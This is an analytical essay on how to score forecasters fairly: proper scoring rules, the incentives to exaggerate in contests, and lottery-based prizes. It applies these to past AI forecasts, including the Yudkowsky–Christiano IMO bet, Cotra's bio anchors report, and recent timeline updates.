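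The 41.5% figure describes one person, and the seven surveys cover only about three years, so a few economic surprises could account for many of the hits and misses. The economists also had to give single numbers, so someone who thought high inflation was unlikely but worth worrying about couldn't say so. The study is therefore better evidence against people who confidently predict extreme outcomes than against people who give those outcomes a 20% chance.

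*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a similar pattern in pop music, from an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit could expect their next single to reach only about 40th to 45th place. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects for their next single. A very big hit usually needs a lot of luck, which the next single won't have.

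### Judging forecasters only on the disasters

Most people look up old forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that if this is the only time anyone checks, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. A careful forecaster must then choose between being accurate and looking good. The stakes can be high. An Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, for failing to warn the public. (The scientists later won their appeal.)

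With a log score, grading forecasts only when the event happens is an extreme case of giving extra credit when the answer is Yes. Suppose a forecaster believes a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, and she will be graded only if it does. She should report 100%, because she loses no points for a false alarm.

Lerch and colleagues show with a simulation that the problem also affects forecasts of quantities. Each outcome is the sum of a part that forecasters can predict and a part they can't, and the predictable part accounts for a third of the variance. One forecaster uses all the available evidence. Another always gives the long-run average, which is zero. The last adds 2.5 to the first one's forecast, with no evidence to justify it.

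| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all the evidence | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always gives the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Adds 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The exaggerator is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme cases. Extreme outcomes happen mostly when the unpredictable part is large. When the outcome is 2, the good forecaster's average forecast is 0.67 and the exaggerator's is 3.17, which is slightly closer.

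The dilemma disappears when the evidence lets forecasters predict nearly all of the variation, because the good forecaster would then score better on the extreme cases too. It therefore matters most for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and financial crises, and hardly at all for eclipses.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that even with the full record, a grader who sorts forecasts by what happened can make an accurate forecaster look wrong. Suppose she gives 100 events a 10% chance and another 100 a 50% chance, and 10 of the first group and 50 of the second happen. Her average forecast for the 60 events that happened was only 43%, so she seems to have underestimated them. If the grader sorts by forecast instead, her forecasts match the outcomes exactly, since the 10% events happened 10% of the time and the 50% events happened half the time.

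A fair test of someone who predicted a crash has to include the years without one. Suppose there is one crash in ten years. A forecaster who says 30% every year beats one who says 10% by 1.099 on the log score in the year of the crash, but finishes 1.163 behind over the decade. Someone who says 90% every year finishes more than 17 points behind the 10% forecaster. The test also needs questions that nobody chose with the answers in mind, and a record of what other people were saying at the time. If the grader found the forecaster by searching for people who had been right, the number of people searched also matters.

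Someone who cares mainly about extreme events can still give them more weight. Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that focus on whether the outcome will exceed a high threshold but count every case, including those where it doesn't. Under one such score, the good forecaster in their simulation gets a penalty of 0.018 and the exaggerator gets 0.575. But the extra weight may not help identify the better forecaster, since the ordinary log score over all cases generally did that at least as well in their tests.

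### When only the top few win

Prizes for the top few encourage exaggeration even if the organizer counts every question. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters and one prize. One believes an event has an 80% chance and the other believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks she has an 80% chance of the prize. This incentive can exist even when the contest uses a proper score, because she only needs a better score than the other forecaster.

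Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) studied two forecasters who each want both a good score and a bonus for beating the other. They proved that such forecasters typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He said afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

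More competitors make risk-taking more valuable. Liu and Tsay describe a model by James March in which, as the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be whoever has the most variable results, regardless of their average. Suppose a careful forecaster's results average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a reckless forecaster's results average 0 with a standard deviation of 3. The careful forecaster is more likely to score above 1 (50% against 37%). But if winning requires a score above 4, the careful forecaster has about a 0.1% chance and the reckless one has about a 9% chance.

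Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions about quantities, in which a perfect forecaster, who knew the true distribution for each question, faced 30 other players. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.46% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected if all 31 players were equally good. Distorting her forecast on one question raised her chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The figures for distorted forecasts may be slightly too high, because Sempere and Lawsen tried many distortions and reported the one that did best, which may have been partly due to chance.

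In one simulation, the benefit of distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared after about ten questions. But in another, with 100 players and 30 questions, a perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while players who stood out a little, deliberately or accidentally, reached it about 15% of the time. In a contest of ten yes-or-no questions, honest, highly skilled forecasters did worse than every other group, including the unskilled. The most successful players were skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. More questions help, but the number needed depends on how many people compete and how many of them gamble.

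Only a few forecasters become famous. Levitt argues that people who make a wild prediction that comes true have every reason to keep mentioning it, while nobody gains much by bringing up the ones that failed. He also notes that pension fund managers often stay close to the consensus, because nobody can blame them much for a mistake that everyone made. People exaggerate when they have more to gain from being right alone than to lose from being wrong alone, and copy the consensus when they have more to lose.

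### Making honesty pay with a lottery

Witkowski and colleagues' solution is to award the prize by lottery and give more accurate forecasters a better chance of winning. Let $R_i$ be forecaster $i$'s score on a scale from 0 to 1, such as one minus the halved Brier score. With $n$ forecasters and one question, her chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(1+R_i-\text{average score of the others}\Bigr)$$

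The forecasters' chances of winning the prize always add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she gets the best chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score, which she does by reporting her true belief. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the forecaster who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of the prize if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

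Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest has to pick its winner partly at random to make honesty always strictly better than every alternative. Without randomness, some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one, because there are infinitely many probabilities to report and only a few possible winners.

The drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. With $n$ forecasters, her chance of winning is at most $2/n$, or 2% in a contest with 100 people, even if she is certain of the right answer and everyone else is certain of the wrong one. For one question and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honest forecasts is better at picking the more accurate forecaster. The organizer also can't use the log score, because its penalties have no limit, so the formula could produce negative probabilities.

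One proposal for contests with many questions is to hold a separate lottery on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins the prize approaches 100%. Forecasters still do best by reporting their true beliefs, as long as they think information about one question has no bearing on the others.

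However, the lottery can take an enormous number of questions to identify the best forecaster. Suppose one of 100 forecasters scores 0.05 better than all the others on average, which is a large advantage. She wins 1.05% of the lotteries and each of the others wins about 1%. After 1,000 questions she can expect 10.5 wins and each rival 10, but luck typically moves each total by about three, so some rival will almost certainly have more. If everyone reported honestly, ranking by average score would probably identify her from the same 1,000 questions, and forecasters have much less reason to report dishonestly when there are that many. The lottery therefore helps most against dishonest reporting in small contests, where it is also worst at finding the best forecaster.

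Sempere and Lawsen also favour lotteries for small tournaments, but warn that people won't work hard if a much better forecast barely improves their chances. In the example above, being much better than everyone else raises a forecaster's chance of winning on each question from 1% to 1.05%. They add that a lottery won't stop exaggeration by forecasters who care more about their reputation than the prize, since those forecasters can enter many contests and publicize only the ones that went well. They suggest, among other things, keeping the winners anonymous, but then employers couldn't use the contest to decide whom to hire.

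### When one early call can tell us more

Denrell says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill, which fits the 25% in the opening example. But that calculation uses only whether each call came true, and forecasters can give a grader much more information than that.

The most basic addition is a probability. Tetlock told Freakonomics that people take "could" to mean anything from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, so someone who says a crash could happen is never wrong. A probability also lets readers judge failures fairly. The skilled forecasters in the opening example are wrong four times in five. If they said 20% each time, their forecasts were as reliable as they claimed, but if they said 90%, they were badly overconfident, even though some of their calls came true.

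An explanation of how the event would come about can help too, but it is weak evidence by itself. Sohn, for example, had an explanation about jeans. Liu and Tsay point out that a successful person's history often contains something distinctive that can be used to build a plausible but untrue story about why they succeeded. An explanation is more useful if it leads to other predictions that could fail. Someone who expects a banking crisis because borrowers can't afford their mortgages might predict that missed payments will rise by next summer, that they will rise first on the newest loans, and that lenders will then tighten their terms.

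Suppose a forecaster makes four such predictions, and skilled forecasters get each one right 70% of the time and other forecasters 40%. If all four come true, the chance that she is skilled rises from 2% to 16% before anyone knows whether the crisis will happen. That is more than the 7.5% she would get from a correct bold call alone. If the crisis then happens, the chance rises to 43%.

These figures assume that each prediction is a separate test. If missed payments on new loans make up most of all missed payments, the first two predictions are nearly the same, and the grader should count them as roughly one. Failed predictions can also count against her. If two of the four fail and the crisis still happens, the chance that she is skilled is about 6%, lower than if she had predicted the crisis without saying how it would happen.

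## What do these scores say about past AI forecasts?

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued about how soon an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. Unlike most old arguments about AI, this one produced two probabilities, a deadline and a test. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his own probability as 8% that, for at least one contest from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win gold. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano counted as exactly 16% after emailing him.

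Christiano later set out detailed terms on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money site Manifold. The terms gave the AI four and a half hours for each day's problems and no partial credit. Its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best one. The deadline remained ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had talked about the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the July contest. Christiano said he would have given about 10% if AIs had until December to attempt the 2025 problems.

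The difference didn't matter in the end. Systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 that July, solving every problem except the sixth, as Willison (2025) reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Christiano confirmed that the answer was Yes.

Two other groups forecast the same milestone in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular threats to humanity and superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives both groups' probabilities.

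| Forecaster | Date | Probability of gold | Log score | Score if no AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nov 2021 | 16% | −1.833 | −0.174 |
| Christiano | Nov 2021 | 8% | −2.526 | −0.083 |
| Domain experts | Jun–Oct 2022 | 8.6% | −2.453 | −0.090 |
| Superforecasters | Jun–Oct 2022 | 2.3% | −3.772 | −0.023 |

Yudkowsky beat Christiano by ln 2 (0.693), or exactly one bit, the amount of "epistemic credit" Christiano had promised him. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have finished 0.091 ahead, or about an eighth of a bit. Both men settled on their probabilities at about the same time and didn't revise them, so averaging their scores over time doesn't change the gap between them. The superforecasters had at least seven more months of evidence than Yudkowsky and still finished 1.94 behind him.

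Yudkowsky and Christiano bet no money, but their probabilities imply a fair bet. Suppose each had divided $1,000 between Yes and No in proportion to his probabilities, and the whole pot was then split in proportion to the amounts they had bet on the correct answer. Yudkowsky would have put $160 on Yes and Christiano $80. If the answer was Yes, Yudkowsky would have gained $333, finishing with $1,333 to Christiano's $667. If it was No, he would have lost $45, finishing with $955 to Christiano's $1,045.

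### How much is one bit worth?

Christiano first suggested that someone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if Yudkowsky won. A commenter thought 1.05 times would be more accurate, and Christiano largely agreed, because each man had thought about the question for only a few hours. The choice of question also matters. Christiano says Yudkowsky picked the claim he disagreed with most, while Yudkowsky says they settled on it only after he had offered several others, including whether the world economy would double within four years before the world ended.

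Christiano had also revised his forecast that same week. At first he thought gold by 2025 was out of reach and put it below 4%. Then he looked up old problems and medal thresholds and moved to 8%. That raised his eventual score by at least 0.693, as much as the gap between him and Yudkowsky, though he hadn't learned anything new about AI. He calls his first reaction a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are.

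He also wrote down in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. If 25% was the right average of his possible future forecasts, four contests without a gold medal should have lowered it only to about 23.7%. Few people in this debate have given critics such a clear way to check whether they changed their forecasts when they should have.

Yudkowsky's forecast wasn't the best available either. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, and another described pushing the Manifold price down from 58% to 40%. A forecast of 40% scores −0.916, which is 0.916 better than Yudkowsky's. The market's early prices deserve only modest weight, because they moved oddly and few traders would tie up play money for years to correct them. Still, Yudkowsky's reputation for being right on this question depends on comparing him with Christiano and the superforecasters.

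The superforecasters' score is also uncertain, because they forecast a range of dates and the score depends on how one converts those dates into a probability of gold by 2025. The institute gets 2.3%, for a log score of −3.772. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* reads the original report as giving 2025 as the superforecasters' 5th percentile, which implies about 5% and a score of −2.996. Yudkowsky has quoted the figure as 1%, which gives −4.605.

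### Experts against superforecasters

The IMO was one of four AI milestones in the tournament that have resolved. The others were scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding long texts).

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
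| IMO gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average log score | −1.553 | −2.596 |

The product of the experts' probabilities for the four results is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. This ratio overstates the evidence in the experts' favour because all four results depended on how quickly language models improved.

The advantage also disappears across all 38 resolved questions, where the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts also expected faster progress on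 AI than the superforecasters did, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Those methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. It would be sensible to include both in any AI forecasting contest as a baseline for judging how much forecasters add.

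### Following one forecast from 2020 to 2026

Ajeya Cotra has publicly revised her AI forecasts over an unusually long period. In 2020 she wrote a report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research since renamed Coefficient Giving, on when transformative AI would arrive. She defined this as AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, or 20% to 30% a year. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, called "biological anchors", to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and she estimated how soon developers could afford it. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

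Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) finds that most of the structure of Cotra's forecast held up. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller underestimates, she predicted that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. After five years at those rates, the real total would be about 230 times the predicted one.

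Cotra had relied mainly on one study of an old image-recognition test, where researchers had already made the easy gains. She had also said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Cotra's original 2020 forecast had put less than a 10% chance on dates that early, so its log score will be below −2.303 if transformative AI arrives by 2030.

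The critics of the report don't all deserve the same credit. Yudkowsky said its dates were too late, partly because he expected researchers to find a new approach that would make its calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late, although no such approach had appeared by the time Alexander wrote. The blogger nostalgebraist mainly objected to the report's dependence on Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, but that dependence turned out not to matter much. He also mentioned in passing that the evidence on algorithms was thin, which was where the model failed. Marius Hobbhahn made the same point with two more years of data, and added that the model's range of dates was too narrow.

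Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043 in a 2023 report by allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. Alexander says that effect had barely begun by early 2026. Davidson therefore seems to have revised the median in the right direction for a reason that explains little of the error so far, but a score would still reward him.

Cotra's own median had moved to 2040 by 2022. By January 2026 she was forecasting much nearer events, including the longest software tasks AI systems would be able to complete by the end of the year. She now works at METR, which tests AI systems and measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. The best system at the time had an even chance of completing a five-hour task. Cotra's median for December was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

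Cotra withdrew that forecast within about seven weeks. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains that a model released in February had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra now expected time horizons to pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

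If her January forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. By the martingale rule, a forecaster who gives an event a 1% chance has at most a 2% chance of later raising that to 50%. Either something very unusual happened in February or her January range was too narrow. The second explanation seems more likely, since she had anchored on a trend that she already suspected was speeding up.

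The quick correction would still improve the score a lot if the figure ends the year above 100 hours. A forecaster who stayed at 1% from mid-January would have a time-averaged log score of −4.605. One who moved from 1% to 50% in early March would have about −1.25, because the first forecast stood for only a seventh of the period. However, METR may never be able to determine whether the figure passed 100 hours, because it has too few long tasks to measure systems this capable.

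By August, Cotra had ten more January predictions to check, five that she had given an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, she judged that AI had already done at least two of the likelier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO. She thought it could probably also make a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and it had not quite managed to make a coherent four-minute film. Of the harder tasks, she counted only a publishable mathematics paper as achieved "in spirit".

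Counted generously, these are three successes on tasks Cotra thought likely and one on a task she thought unlikely. If nothing else had changed by December, her average log score would be −0.639, compared with the −0.500 she should have expected if her probabilities were right. If AI also managed the party and the film, her score would be −0.362. Cotra thinks milestones arrived 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, but a count of ten loosely defined tasks can't confirm that.

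### What groups expected of 2025 and 2026

Larger groups have answered the same forecasting questions, which makes it easier to see whether forecasts were generally too high or too low. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

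| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
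| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were too low on revenue, cybersecurity and computer use, too high on software repairs and public concern, and almost exactly right on two benchmarks. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average log score of −0.715, slightly worse than the −0.693 from answering 50% each time.

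Timing affected the rankings. Some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, and others answered after. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded that forecasting group, came 41st out of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 who answered before o3. So 12% of the later entrants (33 of 275) finished above him, compared with 5% of the earlier ones. The later entrants had better information, though they may also have been better forecasters.

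Cotra came third in the same survey. Her 2020 forecast was probably decades too late, so doing well on one-year forecasts evidently doesn't guarantee a good thirty-year forecast. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the survey as people who expected it later.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues had also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. When they graded its account of 2025, measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though most of its descriptions of events were on track. Weighting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power. *AI 2027* presented its scenario as one plausible future and gave no probabilities for individual events, so the 65% measures the speed of progress and isn't a forecasting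 score.

By October 2026, forecasts from the previous 18 months mostly looked too slow. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared different groups' forecasts from that period. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

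Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but in March 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

This is good evidence that most forecasters' central estimates were too low. It is weaker evidence about which forecasters are skilled, because a single acceleration could have made nearly all of the forecasts wrong. It also reverses part of the previous year's verdict. *AI 2027* would have lost marks in January 2026 for predicting too much, but would have scored much better in October.

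Those authors' expected dates got later during 2025 but have since become earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November 2026, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest dates had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The authors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

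Nobody yet knows whether these late revisions were improvements. The scores for the 35% and 65% forecasts on the question about top experts will differ by 0.619 whichever way it resolves. If that question had opened at the start of 2025, a forecast made in November 2026 would be in effect for only 38% of the question's planned duration, so a time-averaged score would depend mostly on each person's earlier forecasts.

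### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky asked readers to refute his account of Open Philanthropy's history. He believed that the funder and the effective altruists around Oxford had overestimated how long AI would take to arrive and underestimated the chance that it would kill everyone. His main examples were Cotra's median estimate that AI was 30 years away and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He argued that the funder had reached these views by bad reasoning, promoted them over better ones, and used them to decide whom to fund.

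He would count only evidence from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because after that it was socially easy to expect AI soon. He also did not accept the defence that staff had allowed for a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2036. He compared them to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who, while others are calling people to the lifeboats, tells everyone that there is a 10% chance of the ship going down within a week.

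One of Open Philanthropy's defenders, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, agreed that a 30-year median and a 10% risk of ruin fairly summarized the organization's views around 2020. But several people denied that these medians had determined its grants. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and that this was an important reason he ranked the cause as highly as he did. Staff also thought money would do more good in futures where AI came soon, so they aimed much of their spending at those futures.

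This is a strong answer to the charge about money, because a funder can believe an event is unlikely and still spend heavily on it. It doesn't answer the charge about public argument, because if people heard "2050" from a respected institution and relaxed, careful grantmaking wouldn't have undone the harm. Yudkowsky asks what would have happened if Open Philanthropy hadn't existed, which is close to asking for its leave-one-out contribution. He suspects that others might have taken the danger more seriously. His critics reply that the funder was one of the few organizations acting on short timelines. No score can settle that disagreement, and neither side has offered much evidence about what would have happened otherwise.

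They also disagree about whether the funder's views shaped other people's forecasts. Yudkowsky says researchers knew what their funder wanted to hear, and cites its contest for essays that challenged its worldview, where by his account all the prize money went to arguments for later AI and lower risk. He also suggests that the superforecasters' tiny probability of IMO gold shows the same influence, but this is unconvincing because, as one commenter points out, the superforecasters were far more sceptical than Open Philanthropy itself. Cotra's 2020 report predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while in 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. A forecaster trying to please the funder would have predicted higher spending.

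Some people who seem to have revised their forecasts late may have done so earlier. Davidson's report came out two months after ChatGPT, but someone who worked on the report says its basic model existed by December 2021. Another commenter recalls a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but asked for secrecy, fearing others would hear "AI is important" and miss "AI is dangerous". Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reported that in 2017 he and seven colleagues wrote down their median dates for human-level AI, which were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

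Ord's list is good evidence that Oxford had no single view. One of its medians has already proved too early, and two are close to or later than Cotra's. But the forecasts were private, so they gave the public no time to act. Ord published his group's medians eight years later. Keeping a forecast secret for fear of starting a race affects a public score the same way as having no opinion. William MacAskill, another prominent Oxford effective altruist, wrote that his own timelines had been wrong.

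### Does an early critic need a number?

Yudkowsky says his reply to Cotra was essentially that neither of them knew the date, that her premises were false, and that if she insisted on knowing the direction of her error, her dates were too late. He thinks it is better to say "I don't know" than to publish a detailed mistake. Metaculus's scoring rules fit this view in one respect, since a forecaster gets 0 for making no forecast and can get far less for a confident error.

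But claiming that a median is too late commits the speaker to more than a 50% chance that the event will happen by that date. If it does happen by then, the most he can gain over Cotra on that question is ln 2, or one bit, the same amount he gained on the IMO. To earn more credit for expecting AI much sooner, he would have needed to give a probability for an earlier date.

One commenter tried to infer Yudkowsky's median forecast from his 2017 bet with Bryan Caplan and a half-joking December 2022 post, in which he wrote that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. The commenter read the two together as a median between 2028 and 2030 for AI killing everyone, and estimated that Cotra's 2020 view implied about 2056 for AI capable of doing so. On that reading, Yudkowsky's forecast looks better than Cotra's if such AI arrives before 2037 and worse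 if it arrives later.

The break-even date itself depends on how errors are measured. It is 2042, the midpoint between 2028 and 2056, if errors are measured in years, and about 2037 if they are measured as ratios of the time since 2020. Either measure can reward forecasters for reporting their true median. The larger problem is that an ironic bet and a vague phrase aren't a forecast, so Yudkowsky's admirers and critics can each choose the date that suits them.

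Cotra gave enough detail that others could correct her errors, and some people think this deserves separate credit. Kokotajlo says he went through her spreadsheet before ChatGPT was released, changed the values he disagreed with and arrived at a median of about 2030. He regards his later work as building on hers. Yudkowsky replies that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, the intuition must have come first. Kokotajlo accepts that people often fit models to their intuitions, but he remembers the model changing his.

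Cotra's defenders have the better argument on this narrower point. A model that gives different answers for different inputs can still show which input matters, and here it was algorithmic progress. Her framework and the correct growth rate were complements, like the coins in the earlier examples, because neither was enough on its own to produce the later estimate of 2030. Credit by order of arrival would give almost everything to whoever supplied the missing number, while the Shapley value would also give Cotra a substantial share. But this doesn't excuse the original median or an institution that relied on it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argues that it is fairer to criticize a report from a major funder than independent work.

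It is also too early to call the median wrong. The forum user titotal objected that nobody could call forecasts of human-level AI or catastrophe bad, because neither had happened. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra's definition required economic growth of 20% to 30% a year, and put his own median for that at around 2045. Faster progress since then makes the 2050s look less likely, but many people judge her report against much weaker definitions of "AGI".

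The forecasts of catastrophe are even further from being resolved. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely changed either group's forecasts.

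The resolved questions don't help to choose between the experts' and the superforecasters' views on long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that human-level AI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The experts would lead by 2.197 on the log score if he does, and the superforecasters by 0.084 if he doesn't, but neither result would show whether such an AI is likely to kill anyone.

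## What would each score encourage people to say about AI risk?

A scoring system can affect what people say about AI risk immediately, even though questions about catastrophe may take decades to resolve. The public might want forecasters to do five things: publish early, give their reasons, correct themselves openly, make checkable claims, and take on distant or catastrophic questions. The three scoring methods encourage these to very different degrees.

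| Behaviour | Time-averaged log score | Market profit | Contribution measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing early | Reward grows with each day ahead | Reward for trading first, none for publishing | Reward for whoever counts as first |
| Giving reasons | No reward, and a loss on relative scores if rivals catch up | Reward once the forecaster has bought | Reward only if someone can trace what others learned |
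| Correcting oneself in public | Reward for prompt correction | Reward for selling, preferably before explaining why | Reward only if the group's forecast improves |
| Making checkable claims | Essential | Essential, and other people must want to trade | Essential, along with a record of what others thought |
| Distant or catastrophic questions | Weak, because short questions pay sooner | Weak, because the money stays locked up | Weak, because the wait is just as long |

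Time-averaging favours short questions and steady attention. Someone who keeps fifty forecasts about next year's benchmarks up to date will have a track record by January, while someone who spends the same hours on one question about 2040 will have none. Scores that take a plain average over questions can also discourage people from forecasting uncertain events. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average halved Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because she should expect answering to worsen her average. Many of the questions people argue about in AI fall in that range.

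Adding scores up instead of averaging them removes this reason to skip questions, but forecasts about catastrophes still earn few points. Suppose the crowd gives a disaster a 1% chance and the right figure is 6%. A forecaster who works this out can expect to beat the crowd's log score by 0.059. Ana could expect 0.382 for moving her forecast that a bill will pass from 20% to 60% and keeping it there. The disaster forecast earns less than a sixth as much, even though it corrects a sixfold error. An organizer can give the disaster question ten times the weight without weakening the incentive to report honestly, but the forecaster still has to wait for the question to resolve, and only a prepaid bet can reward someone for predicting extinction correctly.

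Scoring people by profit encourages them to keep quiet until they have bought, then campaign for their view. If Ana thinks a contract on a serious AI accident is too cheap at 20 cents, she should buy before telling anyone, and then publish everything that might raise the price. This gives her a reason to explain her view, but no reason to mention evidence against it, and an unsound argument helps her as much as a sound one if it raises the price by the same amount.

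Sempere and Lawsen cite a July 2017 poll by an unknown firm, Delphi Analytica, that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The day after the poll came out, the price of a Stabenow win on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and finished at 70. Someone who had bet against her at 22 cents could have sold at 37. The firm denied trying to move the market, and a political scientist who investigated the poll thought the main motive was probably mischief. A misleading demonstration of a dangerous AI ability could similarly move a small market on AI risk.

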